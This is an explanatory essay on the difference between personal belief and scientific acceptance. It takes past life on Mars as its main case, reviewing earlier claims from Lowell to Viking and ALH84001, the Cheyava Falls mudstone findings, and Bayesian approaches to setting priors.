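# Priors and the risk of being wrong: personal belief and scientific acceptance, with past life on Mars as the main case

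## What is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it as established?

Whether Mars ever had life is one of the oldest open questions in astrobiology, the study of life beyond Earth. The planet is cold and dry today, but liquid water once ran and pooled on its surface, and rovers now examine the rocks that formed there. In 2025 scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover described mudstones that contain organic carbon, tiny nodules and mineral reaction fronts in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*. They proposed these features only as "potential biosignatures", the phrase used in Stony Brook Medicine's *Martian Mudstone Evidence from the Perseverance Rover Is a Potential Biosignature* (2025), and did not claim to have found life. A biosignature is something observed that life could have produced, and it stays "potential" until researchers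 have reasonably explored and excluded non-biological causes.

Suppose an astrobiologist has read all this and thinks Mars probably once had life. A journal asks her to review a manuscript claiming that it did, based on evidence of about the same quality, and she recommends rejection. She is consistent in rejecting a paper whose conclusion she thinks is probably true, provided she means that nobody has established the conclusion, not that it is false.

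A degree of belief, which philosophers also call credence, is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The astrobiologist's degree of belief in past life on Mars might be 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief sets out one standard way to give such a number a meaning, through betting. At 0.6, she should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Mars had life and nothing if it did not. The number describes what the evidence entitles her to think, and she can be unsure whether Mars had life even though it either did or didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) makes the same point about crimes.

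Her prior is her degree of belief before she takes a given piece of evidence into account, say 0.4 before she read about the mudstones. Her posterior is her degree of belief afterwards, here 0.6. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To move from 0.4 to 0.6 by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for such changes, she must have judged the mudstone features a little over twice as probable if Mars once had life as if it never did. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a piece of evidence, so 0.6 will be her prior when the next result comes in.

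The remaining terms concern what a community does with a claim. Acceptance is treating a claim as settled, so that others can build on it without arguing for it again. Planetary scientists would have accepted past life on Mars if they stopped designing instruments to find out whether there were organisms and began designing them to study how the organisms lived. An evidential threshold is the strength of evidence, or the probability, at which a community accepts a claim. A journal that would print the announcement only at 0.99 has set a threshold far above the astrobiologist's 0.6. A false positive is the acceptance of a false claim, as would happen if textbooks reported Martian life but ordinary chemistry had made the nodules. The nodules themselves would also be called a false positive, because they would look like a sign of life but not be made by life. A false negative is the failure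 to accept a true claim, as would happen if microbes had made the nodules but scientists still treated the question as open.

### Belief as a feeling, acceptance as a policy

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished the two attitudes in his 1992 book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* (McKaughan and Elliott, 2015) ranks his account among the most influential. For Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and a person keeps this disposition while thinking about something else. To accept a claim is to "have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it (quoted in Soter, *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*). Someone who accepts a claim uses it as a premise, whether or not it feels true.

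People mostly don't choose their beliefs. The astrobiologist cannot raise her probability from 0.6 to 0.9 just because a grant depends on it; only evidence, or what she takes for evidence, will change it. But she can choose whether to accept a claim, and she can accept it for one purpose and not for another. Soter describes a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while she argues in court, and who may drop that premise over brunch with friends. Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees while acceptance is all or nothing, since a person either reasons from a premise or leaves it out.

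Unlike the lawyer, who accepts a claim without believing it, the astrobiologist believes a claim without accepting it. Two other examples are closer to her case. In the first, which McKaughan and Elliott borrow from the philosopher Keith Frankish, a man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to point it at a person he loves and pull the trigger, and he reasonably declines to rely on his belief. The second is Michael Bratman's, and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A person about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but refuse to take that for granted until she has tested it, because a great deal depends on it and checking is a good general habit. Both people keep their beliefs but decline to act as though the matter were closed. Scientific acceptance works similarly on the same entry's account. A scientist who accepts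 a theory stops inquiring into its truth and becomes willing to base her own research on it, though new evidence may reopen the question.

Some philosophers have doubted that belief and acceptance are distinct. Bas van Fraassen held that scientists can accept a theory without believing it to be true, and critics replied that acceptance of his kind simply is belief. Van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, so the question is whether accepting a theory requires assigning it a high probability. *Acceptance without Belief* (1990) sides with him and argues that it does not. This weakens the accuser's assumption that belief and acceptance must always go together, but it doesn't by itself clear the astrobiologist, who assigns the claim a fairly high probability and withholds acceptance. The gun and ladder examples support her better.

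Belief and acceptance also differ when claims are combined. Suppose a researcher believes anything whose probability exceeds 0.9. Two independent claims at 0.94 each would pass, but the claim that both are true would not, because its probability is only about 0.88. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, uses figures like these to argue that logic constrains beliefs less tightly than one might expect. It does constrain the claims that a person treats as given when trying to understand something, which Dellsén regards as a kind of acceptance. A geologist who takes it as given that Mars had life, and that ancient lake muds preserved traces of it, must also accept what follows from the two together. If the two premises were independent and each had a probability of 0.6, the chance that both are true would be 0.36, so a claim that is sensible to believe to degree 0.6 can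 still be a poor premise for further reasoning.

"More likely than not" is weaker than what most people mean by belief. Under the Lockean thesis, a person is justified in believing something outright when her rational degree of belief exceeds some threshold, which is 0.9 in Dellsén's illustrations. Even a very high degree of belief may not be enough. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery can have a 0.9999 degree of belief that she will lose and still, on one common intuition, regard the draw as an open question. So the astrobiologist might never say "I believe Mars had life", and her consistency doesn't depend on whether she would.

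"Acceptance" can mean several things, and McKaughan and Elliott find authors using "belief" and "acceptance" for "a bewildering variety of different distinctions". Cohen's acceptance is one person's policy, whereas a journal or a discipline accepts claims on behalf of many people. The closest match to this communal sense in McKaughan and Elliott's survey is what the philosopher Hugh Lacey calls holding a claim, which means counting it as established scientific knowledge. Lacey requires that scientists have addressed every objection raised so far and do not reasonably anticipate more. The astrobiologist could adopt past life on Mars as a private working premise when deciding which rock to study next, and still vote against counting it as established knowledge.

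### The police commissioner's tip

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on probability and reasoning, drew a similar distinction by asking what counts as evidence. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that a good friend, the city's police commissioner, tells you in confidence who the local crime boss is. You would be foolhardy to insult the man, so the tip must be strong evidence in the broadest sense. *Rational Evidence* (Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, 2020) defines evidence in this sense as any observation whose likelihood depends on whether the hypothesis is true. A commissioner is much more likely to name a man who runs the city's crime than a man who doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1 and the tip should make you more confident that the man is the crime boss.

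No court would convict someone on a police commissioner's tip alone. Yudkowsky grants that a city which locked up everyone its commissioner named might at first catch many crime bosses and few innocent people. But the power would attract corruption, the real bosses would work harder to stay anonymous, and the proportion of innocent prisoners would grow. Courts therefore exclude even tips that are good evidence individually, because of what would happen if they relied on such tips routinely.

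The tip is not a scientific finding either. Yudkowsky defines science as generalizations that anyone can test again by experiment without trusting an authority, and nobody can test a private conversation between friends that way. He also gives the example of his own statement that he is wearing white socks as he writes. Readers may reasonably believe him, and he could swear to it in court, but they could not verify it by experiment. Legal and scientific standards each admit only some rational evidence, and science does so to maintain "a protected pool of beliefs" that are especially reliable. Yudkowsky calls these standards pragmatic choices. For instance, nothing in nature requires the cut-off for statistical significance to be 0.05. In a comment under the essay, he adds that all scientific evidence must still be rational evidence, so a community is not free to admit observations that have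 no bearing on the truth.

The definition fits Mars badly in one respect, because past life there is a claim about history, and Yudkowsky says that historical knowledge is not scientific knowledge. We may believe that Alexander the Great existed, but we depend on Plutarch and cannot check everything for ourselves. When a reader asked whether a paper on a single supernova would then fail to count as science, Yudkowsky replied that the data are scientific evidence, since astronomers can use them to generalize about supernovae, but that the particular sighting remains a historical truth. By that standard, "Mars once had life" could never enter the protected pool, however good the evidence became, which seems too strict. Since nobody can repeat a past event, a more workable test is whether other people can repeat the examination of the evidence. We cannot re-examine what Plutarch described, but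 laboratories with different instruments could all measure the same piece of Martian mudstone if a spacecraft brought it to Earth. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, writes that the carbon could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only returned samples can settle which.

### What a verdict leaves alone

Courts set a threshold for accepting a claim without telling jurors what to believe. In Anglo-American civil suits, on the probabilistic reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, the plaintiff wins if the evidence makes the claim more than 0.5 probable. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts have declined to put a number on that standard, and writers usually assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion. Suppose a juror has heard all the evidence and thinks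 the probability that the defendant did it is 0.8. She should acquit him in a criminal trial but find against him in a civil suit over the same act, even though her belief is the same in both. After the acquittal, she may still think he is probably guilty and act on that belief, for example by refusing to lend him money.

The usual reason for the higher standard of proof in criminal trials is that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The legal scholar Picinali objects to changing the standard from case to case according to how bad a mistake would be, because jurors have to decide what to believe about disputed facts, and the harm a mistake would do is a reason for acting in some way, not for thinking that the defendant did it. This objection is strong if a verdict reports a belief. Cohen (1991), in *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?*,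 argues instead that findings should rest on what jurors accept. A juror chooses what to find even though she can't choose how convinced she feels, and evidence strong enough for one kind of finding may be too weak for another.

A threshold stated purely as a probability leaves out the strength of the evidence. In Charles Nesson's example, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them attack and kill the guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is guilty with probability 0.99, higher than either number that writers usually assume for reasonable doubt, yet most people who consider the case think a court could not convict him on that alone. Some theorists call this reaction a bias, pointing out that juries readily act on eyewitness testimony, which is often unreliable. Few have defended that position, according to the Stanford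 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though the explanations that would vindicate the reaction all face objections. An astrobiologist could be in the same position as the prosecutor if her confidence in past life on Mars came entirely from general reasoning about how readily life begins on wet planets. She might have a high probability but no evidence from Mars itself to show a referee. A journal can therefore reasonably consider the strength of the evidence in a manuscript as well as the probability of its conclusion.

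Scientific acceptance differs from a court verdict because it has no deadline. A court generally has to choose between two verdicts, but scientists can leave a question open for decades, so a referee who rejects a paper claiming past life on Mars is not concluding that Mars never had life.

But consistency is easy to achieve. The astrobiologist would be just as consistent with a degree of belief of 0.06, and so would a journal that demanded near-certainty or one that demanded very little. How strongly she should believe the claim depends on whether her prior and likelihood ratio are reasonable. Whether scientists should accept it also depends on how much harm a false positive or false negative would do. Both questions would be easier to answer if anyone knew how often life arises on planets like early Mars and how often lifeless chemistry leaves nodules like these in mud. Nobody knows either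 frequency, and how to proceed without them is a third question, probably the hardest.

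## What has been found on Mars, and how have earlier claims of life fared?

Scientists have announced signs of life on Mars several times since the 1890s, but no announcement has won lasting acceptance. The claims failed for quite different reasons, which affects how much their failure should count against the evidence rovers are collecting now.

### Claims made through telescopes

The American astronomer Percival Lowell drew fine straight lines on his maps of Mars and inferred that they were canals, dug by intelligent Martians to carry water across a drying planet. Scientific American's *Has NASA already found life on Mars?* reproduces one of these maps, which he made for the magazine's October 1894 issue. Many other astronomers could not see the lines, and photographs taken by spacecraft from 1965 onwards showed no canals. Lowell had mostly joined up faint, unconnected markings at the limit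 of what he could see, so the claim failed without anyone having to find a lifeless process that makes canals.

In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton reported that something had absorbed particular wavelengths of the light he received from Mars. He attributed these absorption bands to organic molecules and thought it "extremely likely that plant life exists on Mars". Two years later he considered and ruled out carbonate minerals as an alternative. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023) recount in *Confidence of Life Detection* that one group proposed a non-biological explanation in 1965, and another soon afterwards traced the bands to deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the Earth's atmosphere, through which Sinton had observed Mars. He was right that carbonates were not responsible, but both explanations he compared assumed that the signal came from Mars.

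### The Viking landers

NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars on July 20, 1976, and Viking 2 landed elsewhere on the planet a few weeks later. They are still the only spacecraft that anyone has sent to the surface of another world to look for living organisms. Each carried three biology experiments:

- The gas exchange experiment added water and nutrients to soil and measured any gases that came off, in case something was breathing.
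- The labelled release experiment added nutrients containing radioactive carbon. If microbes digested them, radioactive carbon dioxide should appear.
- The pyrolytic release experiment did roughly the reverse. It exposed soil to radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide, and tested whether anything had built the carbon into organic molecules, as plants do.

At both Viking landing sites, soil in the labelled release experiment gave off radioactive gas. "If you looked at just that experiment, it could not have been more positive," the mission director, Tom Young, told Scientific American. But each lander's mass spectrometer, an instrument for identifying molecules, seemed to find no organic matter in the soil. Nobody could explain how life could exist without organic molecules, so the team concluded that present-day Mars was lifeless. NASA did not land there again until 1997.

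In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorate in the soil of the Martian arctic. Perchlorates are salts that tend to destroy organic molecules when heated, and Viking's mass spectrometer heated its samples. Chris McKay, an astrobiologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and others argued that the instrument had destroyed the molecules it was meant to detect. The Curiosity rover found perchlorate about 3,500 miles from the Phoenix site in 2013, and both Curiosity and Perseverance have since detected organic compounds. Viking had also detected methane containing chlorine. *In-situ preservation of nitrogen-bearing organics in Noachian Martian carbonates* (2020) lists this among the signs of organic matter near the Martian surface.

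The discovery of perchlorate therefore removed the main reason for ruling out life, but it also provided a non-biological explanation for the labelled release result. Radiation at the surface breaks perchlorate into highly reactive compounds that can attack organic molecules without heat, and these could have broken down the nutrients. Some of the nutrients could also have decomposed into carbon dioxide on their own. If so, the radioactive gas was likely to appear whether or not the soil contained microbes, and its likelihood ratio is much closer to 1 than it seemed in 1976.

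Gil Levin, who led the labelled release experiment, never accepted a non-biological explanation for its results. According to Young, he was convinced until he died that there was life on Mars. He deserves some credit for suspecting that Mars had organic molecules when the official result was that it did not. A non-biological explanation that could account for his data does not prove that chemistry produced them, but it does refute his argument that only life could have.

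The chemist Steven Benner bases his case on the pyrolytic release experiment instead. Christopher House, an astrobiologist at Pennsylvania State University, says the experiment met the team's pre-launch definition of a positive result. The scientists who ran it dismissed the result as a false positive because it made no sense on a planet thought to have no organic matter. Benner argues that something in the soil was turning gas into organic molecules, and that perchlorate cannot explain this because oxidants break such molecules down. He thinks it "more likely than not" that Mars has life today, and that Viking probably detected it.

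McKay finds Benner's argument hard to dismiss if its assumptions are right, because chemistry that builds organic matter would be difficult to explain without life on such an oxidizing planet. But both men say the experiment needs more work, and Benner's peers regard his views on Viking as controversial. McKay also calls pyrolytic release the "orphan of the Viking trio". If few people have studied the result, the lack of a non-biological explanation isn't very surprising, which weakens Benner's case.

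### The meteorite from the Allan Hills

In 1984 searchers in Antarctica's Allan Hills found a Martian meteorite, now known as ALH84001. In 1996 David McKay (not the Chris McKay who reassessed Viking) and colleagues reported that it contained evidence of ancient microbes, including tiny structures that looked like fossils. President Clinton spoke about the finding on television. The team conceded from the start that lifeless processes could easily explain each feature separately. According to Vickers and colleagues, it argued that no such process could explain all of them together.

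An argument of this kind depends on whether the features are independent. Suppose a rock has four features, and lifeless chemistry produces each of them in one rock out of ten. If they arise independently, only one lifeless rock in 10,000 will have all four. If a single process tends to produce them together, the figure could be close to one in ten, and the full set is hardly more impressive than one feature alone. (The numbers are invented.)

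Over the following years, other researchers worked out lifeless explanations for the evidence. In 2022 Steele and colleagues attributed it to two related reactions between water and rock on early Mars: serpentinization, in which water alters minerals rich in iron and magnesium, and carbonation, which turns minerals into carbonates. Vickers and colleagues say this "arguably" ended the case for life in the meteorite. The meteorite is still useful because its carbonates formed in water near the Martian surface around four billion years ago. Researchers were long unsure whether the organic matter in them was Martian or Antarctic contamination, but *In-situ preservation of nitrogen-bearing organics in Noachian Martian carbonates* argued that nitrogen-bearing organic molecules had survived in them from early Mars.

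### Why the failures do not give an error rate

Lowell, Sinton and the 1996 team all claimed evidence of life on Mars, and all three claims failed. This count excludes Viking because the mission team announced no discovery and a few scientists still dispute the result. Three failures are too few to show that such claims nearly always fail, even if the three cases were a random sample. If only 37 percent of claims failed in the long run, three out of three would still fail about one time in twenty, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

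These earlier claims are not a random sample either. People retell them because they failed, and nobody has yet confirmed a claim of life on Mars to compare them with. The mistakes also have little in common. Lowell drew things that did not exist, Sinton measured Earth's air instead of Mars's, and the 1996 team misread real features of a Martian meteorite. A rover that holds its instruments a few centimeters from a stone will not repeat Sinton's mistake. Only the meteorite closely resembles the evidence scientists are debating today, and one case is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

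We also can't learn much from these failures about whether Mars had life. Someone who became more confident because of Sinton's bands should have returned to her earlier level of confidence when she learned where the bands came from, but she had no reason to go below it.

Corrections can take years or decades. Sinton's claim lasted eight years. Phoenix found perchlorate 32 years after Viking landed, and Steele's paper came 26 years after the announcement about the meteorite. The main paper on the Cheyava Falls mudstone appeared in September 2025, so critics have had little more than a year to examine it.

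### The Cheyava Falls mudstone

Perseverance has been exploring Jezero Crater, which once held a lake, since February 2021. In July 2024 it examined a reddish mudstone, nicknamed Cheyava Falls, in the valley of a river that had fed the lake. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues describe the rock and its surroundings in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, the paper that proposed the "potential biosignatures". The rock is dotted with dark nodules 0.1 to 0.2 millimeters across, which the team nicknamed poppy seeds. It also has larger marks, called leopard spots, which measure up to a millimeter and have dark rims around paler centers.

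The nodules and the dark rims contain more iron, phosphorus and zinc than the mud around them. Their proportions of iron and phosphorus match vivianite, an iron phosphate. The pale centers contain iron and sulfur, probably as the iron sulfide greigite, though the clearest measurement of it comes from another spot on the same block. Both identifications rest on chemical proportions and color, because the crystals are too small for the rover to identify by their structure. The team concluded that the marks grew in place after the mud settled, because grains carried in by water would probably have formed layers, and the marks are not arranged in layers.

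The mud was rusty when it arrived, meaning that its iron was oxidized, or had lost electrons. Something later gave electrons to the iron and to sulfur, a change called reduction. The donor was likely organic carbon. Across four of the targets Perseverance examined in the area, the rock with the strongest organic signal was the least red and had the most vivianite and greigite, while the target with no detectable organic matter was the reddest and had the least of both. Four targets are not many, but we would expect this pattern if organic carbon had driven the reaction.

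Many microbes on Earth get energy from this reaction. They consume organic matter and pass its electrons to iron or sulfate, and vivianite and iron sulfides can form as by-products. Hurowitz and colleagues ask whether the same reaction could have happened on Mars without microbes, and they take this non-biological explanation as their null hypothesis, the one to test first.

The iron is fairly easy to explain without life. Many organic compounds can reduce oxidized iron at temperatures between 10 and 80 °C without any help from organisms, and the organic matter itself could have formed on Mars without life or come from space. Nobody knows yet whether the compounds in these rocks can reduce iron this way. Another nonbiological process starts from pyrite (fool's gold), but it requires acidic water and grains of pyrite in the original mud, and the rocks show signs of neither.

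The sulfide seems harder to explain without life. Organic matter can turn sulfate into sulfide without microbes, but below about 150 to 200 °C the reaction is extremely slow. The team found no clear sign that the rock had ever been that hot. Burial could have heated it to 150 °C only at a depth of more than about five kilometers. Alternatively, hot magma could have released sulfide gas into groundwater, which then carried the sulfide to the cool mud. But Perseverance had found no evidence of such a source in the parts of the crater it explored earlier.

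Both difficulties depend on things the team looked for and did not find, so a later discovery could remove either one. Finding a hidden source of sulfide or evidence of past heating would make the non-biological explanation much more plausible. So would an experiment showing that sulfate reacts faster at low temperature than chemists think, perhaps with the help of some mineral in the mud.

The comparison with Earth is also disputed. Scientific American reports that microbes usually make such spots in rocks on Earth, but Hurowitz and colleagues are more cautious. They note that some researchers have proposed a biological influence on similar terrestrial "reduction spots" and that others disagree. The features are also not independent, because a single flow of electrons from organic carbon could produce the vivianite, the greigite and the loss of red color, whether or not microbes were involved.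 Someone updating her degree of belief should therefore treat them as closer to one piece of evidence than three, with most of its force coming from the greigite, an iron sulfide.

### Organic molecules in two craters

On June 24, 2026, Ashley Murphy of the Planetary Science Institute and colleagues reported macromolecular carbon, a large and complex network of carbon atoms, in Cheyava Falls and a second mudstone nearby, Walhalla Glades. Perseverance had detected it by shining a laser on the rocks and analyzing the light that came back. Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars* reports that scientists had previously found such carbon in Martian meteorites and at a single point in an igneous rock in Jezero. This was the first time it had been detected at several sites on the surface, and the first time in Martian mudstone.

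*Ancient Martian River Channel Yields Complex Organics* (Tognetti, 2026) reports that the carbon lay less than the thickness of a sheet of paper below the surface. Radiation and oxidants should destroy organic matter there. Kyle Uckert of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told ScienceAlert that the rock may have been exposed only recently, or that minerals may have shielded the carbon (*We may be one step closer to answering the most tantalizing cosmic question*). Either way, material from deeper in the rock may be better preserved.

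Macromolecular carbon reveals little about its origin. On Earth it occurs in and around fossil microbes, but hot water circulating through rock can also produce it, and many meteorites contain it. Adrian Broz, one of Murphy's coauthors, told Eos that finding it close to the leopard spots lends credence to the idea that it is a potential biosignature. This seems only partly right. The lifeless explanation of the spots also requires organic carbon in the mud, so finding it there supports both explanations. Broz added that processes without life may have made all these features on Mars.

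Curiosity, which has worked in Gale Crater since 2012, detected decane, undecane and dodecane in a mudstone about 3.7 billion years old. These alkanes, which have ten, eleven and twelve carbon atoms, are the longest hydrocarbon chains yet found on Mars. *Life on Mars?* (2026) describes them as what one would expect if heat had broken down longer fatty acids, but treats their origin as unresolved. Fatty acids are of interest because cell membranes on Earth contain them.

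Researchers then examined whether lifeless sources could have supplied the molecules. Meteorites were an obvious candidate because so many have struck Mars. Amy Williams, an astrobiologist at the University of Florida, told Scientific American that meteorites would have had difficulty delivering the original fatty acids, the longest of which would be longer than any found in a meteorite. This counts against delivery from space but doesn't exclude chemistry on Mars itself, since certain geological processes can make similar molecules under the right conditions, according to SciTechDaily. Researchers also had to infer the size of the original fatty acids, because cosmic radiation and then Curiosity's own instrument probably broke them into the fragments that it measured.

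Another Curiosity experiment used a chemical reagent to release molecules that are otherwise hard to detect. *Diverse organic molecules on Mars revealed by the first SAM TMAH experiment* (April 2026) identifies more than 20 of them. One, benzothiophene, is also found in the complex carbon in meteorites. The rovers have thus established that ancient Mars had varied organic matter at sites more than 3,500 kilometers apart, but not that anything alive made it. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* (2026) points out that most of life's building blocks form naturally without life.

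Chris McKay calls the leopard spots and the alkanes "permissive evidence of life". He says microbes could have left them, but the evidence is "not persuasive". Michael Tice, who helped lead the Cheyava Falls study, told Texas A&M University (2026) that some Martian rocks may preserve organic matter from before any life existed, a period for which Earth has no equivalent record. Such rocks would interest scientists even if Mars never had life.

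### Bringing the rock to Earth

Perseverance drilled a core, named Sapphire Canyon, from almost the same spot on Cheyava Falls that it had analyzed. Hurowitz and colleagues conclude that sensitive laboratory instruments on Earth could make the measurements needed to determine the origin of the core's minerals and organic matter. The core is in a sealed tube aboard the rover, and no spacecraft is on its way to collect it.

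NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to bring the samples to Earth through a joint program, Mars Sample Return. Its estimated cost rose to about $11 billion, with the samples not arriving until 2040, although $8 billion and 2035 were feasible according to another review. Smith (2026) describes the program's end in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*. In January 2025, NASA's outgoing administrator left the choice of design to the incoming Trump administration, which instead proposed canceling the program in its 2026 budget request. Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions but did not earmark it for returning samples.

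NASA is starting again with a study of ways to retrieve Perseverance's samples. A team will begin work in January 2027, and its final report is due in the winter of 2027–2028 (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). The study will recommend an approach, but NASA has not committed to a mission.

China will probably bring back Martian rock first. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028 and return about 500 grams of material in 2031. But Tianwen-3 will collect its own samples rather than Perseverance's, so it could find evidence of life elsewhere on Mars and still leave the origin of the leopard spots unknown. Two other missions will not explain the spots either. Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover, also due to launch in 2028, will study Mars without returning samples, and Japan's MMX spacecraft, which has already launched (Live Science, *World's first round-trip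 mission to Mars has launched*, 2026), will bring back material from the planet's largest moon. Even if NASA chose a design as soon as its study ended and matched the fastest schedule that reviewers thought feasible for the old program, the Cheyava Falls core would probably not reach a laboratory before the second half of the 2030s.

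## How should a person arrive at a probability for past life on Mars?

While the Cheyava Falls core remains on Mars, anyone estimating the probability of past life there has to use existing evidence from rovers and meteorites. The calculation consists of multiplying two numbers, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing them.

The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

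posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at 10 percent and learns of a rock whose features are ten times more probable if Mars had life than if it did not. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by ten gives 10 to 9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53 percent. Other starting points lead to very different results:

| Prior | Posterior, likelihood ratio 2 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 10 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 100 |
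|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

By a common convention, a likelihood ratio of 10 counts as "strong evidence". It raises the probability to 91 percent for the person in the bottom row but only 1 percent for the person in the top row, and neither has made a mistake. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (Kipping and Wright, 2023) points out that only the likelihood ratio depends on the data, so it alone measures what an experiment taught us. "Strong" therefore describes how far the evidence should move someone, and the probability she reaches also depends on her prior.

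### Where a prior could come from

Priors usually come from base rates. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient has a disease starts from how common the disease is. For Mars we would need the share of similar planets that have had life, and Earth is the only planet where anyone has found life.

It is also unclear which planets count as similar. If we choose rocky planets that had rivers and lakes early in their history, Earth is the only one for which we know whether it had life, and it did. If we choose all the planets and moons that spacecraft have visited, Earth is one inhabited world among many with no sign of life. This is a reference class problem, because the base rate depends on which group we put Mars in, and the data do not determine the right group.

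Earth is also a poor sample because, however rare life is, anyone who asks about it will live on a planet that has it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work out how much we can learn from our own existence. If the universe has N suitable sites, each with the same small chance, p, of producing life and then conscious observers, the probability that observers arise somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million sites, this is about 63 percent if p is one in a million and practically 100 percent if p is one in a thousand, so a thousandfold increase in p makes the existence of observers only about 1.6 times more probable. Our existence is therefore strong evidence only against values of p well below 1/N. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, puts the number of rocky planets in the observable universe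 at roughly 10^21, so p could be extremely small without making our existence surprising.

The statistician Radford Neal proposed a different rule, which would make our existence strong evidence that life is common. He says you should condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere, which is more likely if there are more inhabited planets. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. If her prior for how often life arises is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, she can use Neal's rule to conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites. They avoid this result by treating Alice as if she had been picked at random from all observers, which cancels the advantage of a large population. Their rule seems better, since Alice shouldn't be able to learn how common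 life is just from the fact that she exists.

Picking Alice at random again requires a reference class, this time of observers. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does little harm. Suppose Alice knows only that she was born in Wales, and starts out thinking it equally likely that Wales or the United States has more people. Her birthplace should then raise her probability that Wales has more people from 50 to 75 percent. She gets the same answer if she counts herself among everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, provided she reasons about proportions rather than population sizes. This helps us decide which observers we represent, but not which planets resemble early Mars.

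### Life's early start on Earth

Life on Earth began roughly when the planet became habitable, or soon after. If life rarely starts, such an early start looks surprisingly lucky.

Life started early on Earth, but evolution then took about four billion years to produce anyone who could wonder about that. If evolution always takes that long, planets where life started late don't have anyone to wonder about it yet. Everyone who does wonder will then see an early start on their own planet, even if early starts are very rare.

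Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, built this selection effect into a simple model. They assumed that a habitable but lifeless planet has a constant chance per unit of time of producing life, without modeling the chemistry. If that chance is tiny, and life nevertheless arose in time for us to evolve, it was equally likely to arise at any point in the available window. The probability of a start as early as Earth's is then the fraction of the window that had passed when life appeared. If the chance is very high, an early start is nearly certain. The likelihood ratio favoring the high chance over the tiny one is therefore the length of the window divided by the time life took to appear.

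In their "optimistic" case, life appeared within the first 0.2 billion years of a 3-billion-year window, a ratio of 15. In their conservative cases, life took 0.8 billion years of a 0.9-billion-year window, a ratio of only 1.1. The ratio rises to 300 if life began within 10 million years, but they had no direct evidence that it did.

Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors for the rate at which life starts. One spread belief evenly over rates, another over average waiting times, and a third over orders of magnitude. The first two practically determined the answer, in opposite directions, and the data made almost no difference. Spiegel and Turner preferred the third, which treats a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per billion years as being as likely as one between 1 and 10. Even in the optimistic case, it left a 12 percent chance that life starts less than once per billion years on a suitable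 planet, and that chance would be higher if the prior allowed lower rates. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had concluded in 2002 that life is probably common. Spiegel and Turner traced this conclusion to a prior that unintentionally favored high rates, as Brewer had done in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008).

The astronomer David Kipping tried to avoid the dispute over priors in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). Spiegel and Turner had assumed fixed values for how long evolution takes to produce intelligent observers, but Kipping treated that time as a second unknown. He compared only two extremes, life starting very quickly and life starting very slowly, so his ratio did not depend on a prior for the rate. The earliest undisputed microfossils favored a quick start by at least 2.8 to 1. Disputed carbon traces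 in older crystals raised the ratio to 8.7 to 1.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) updated the figure after other researchers dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Earth probably had oceans by 4.4 billion years ago, so life took at most about 200 million years to appear. Kipping assumed that Earth stays habitable for complex life for 5.3 billion years. If life and intelligence are both slow to arise but both appear within that time, his model gives a chance of about 0.3 percent that life appears in the first 200 million years and observers appear about when we did. If life starts almost at once and only intelligence is slow, the chance is about 3.8 percent. The ratio is 13 to 1 in favor of a rapid start. This is a minimum, because the ratio rises if intelligence evolves faster. It also stays at 10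 or above whatever lifespan he assumes for the biosphere, even if some unknown civilization arose 535 million years ago.

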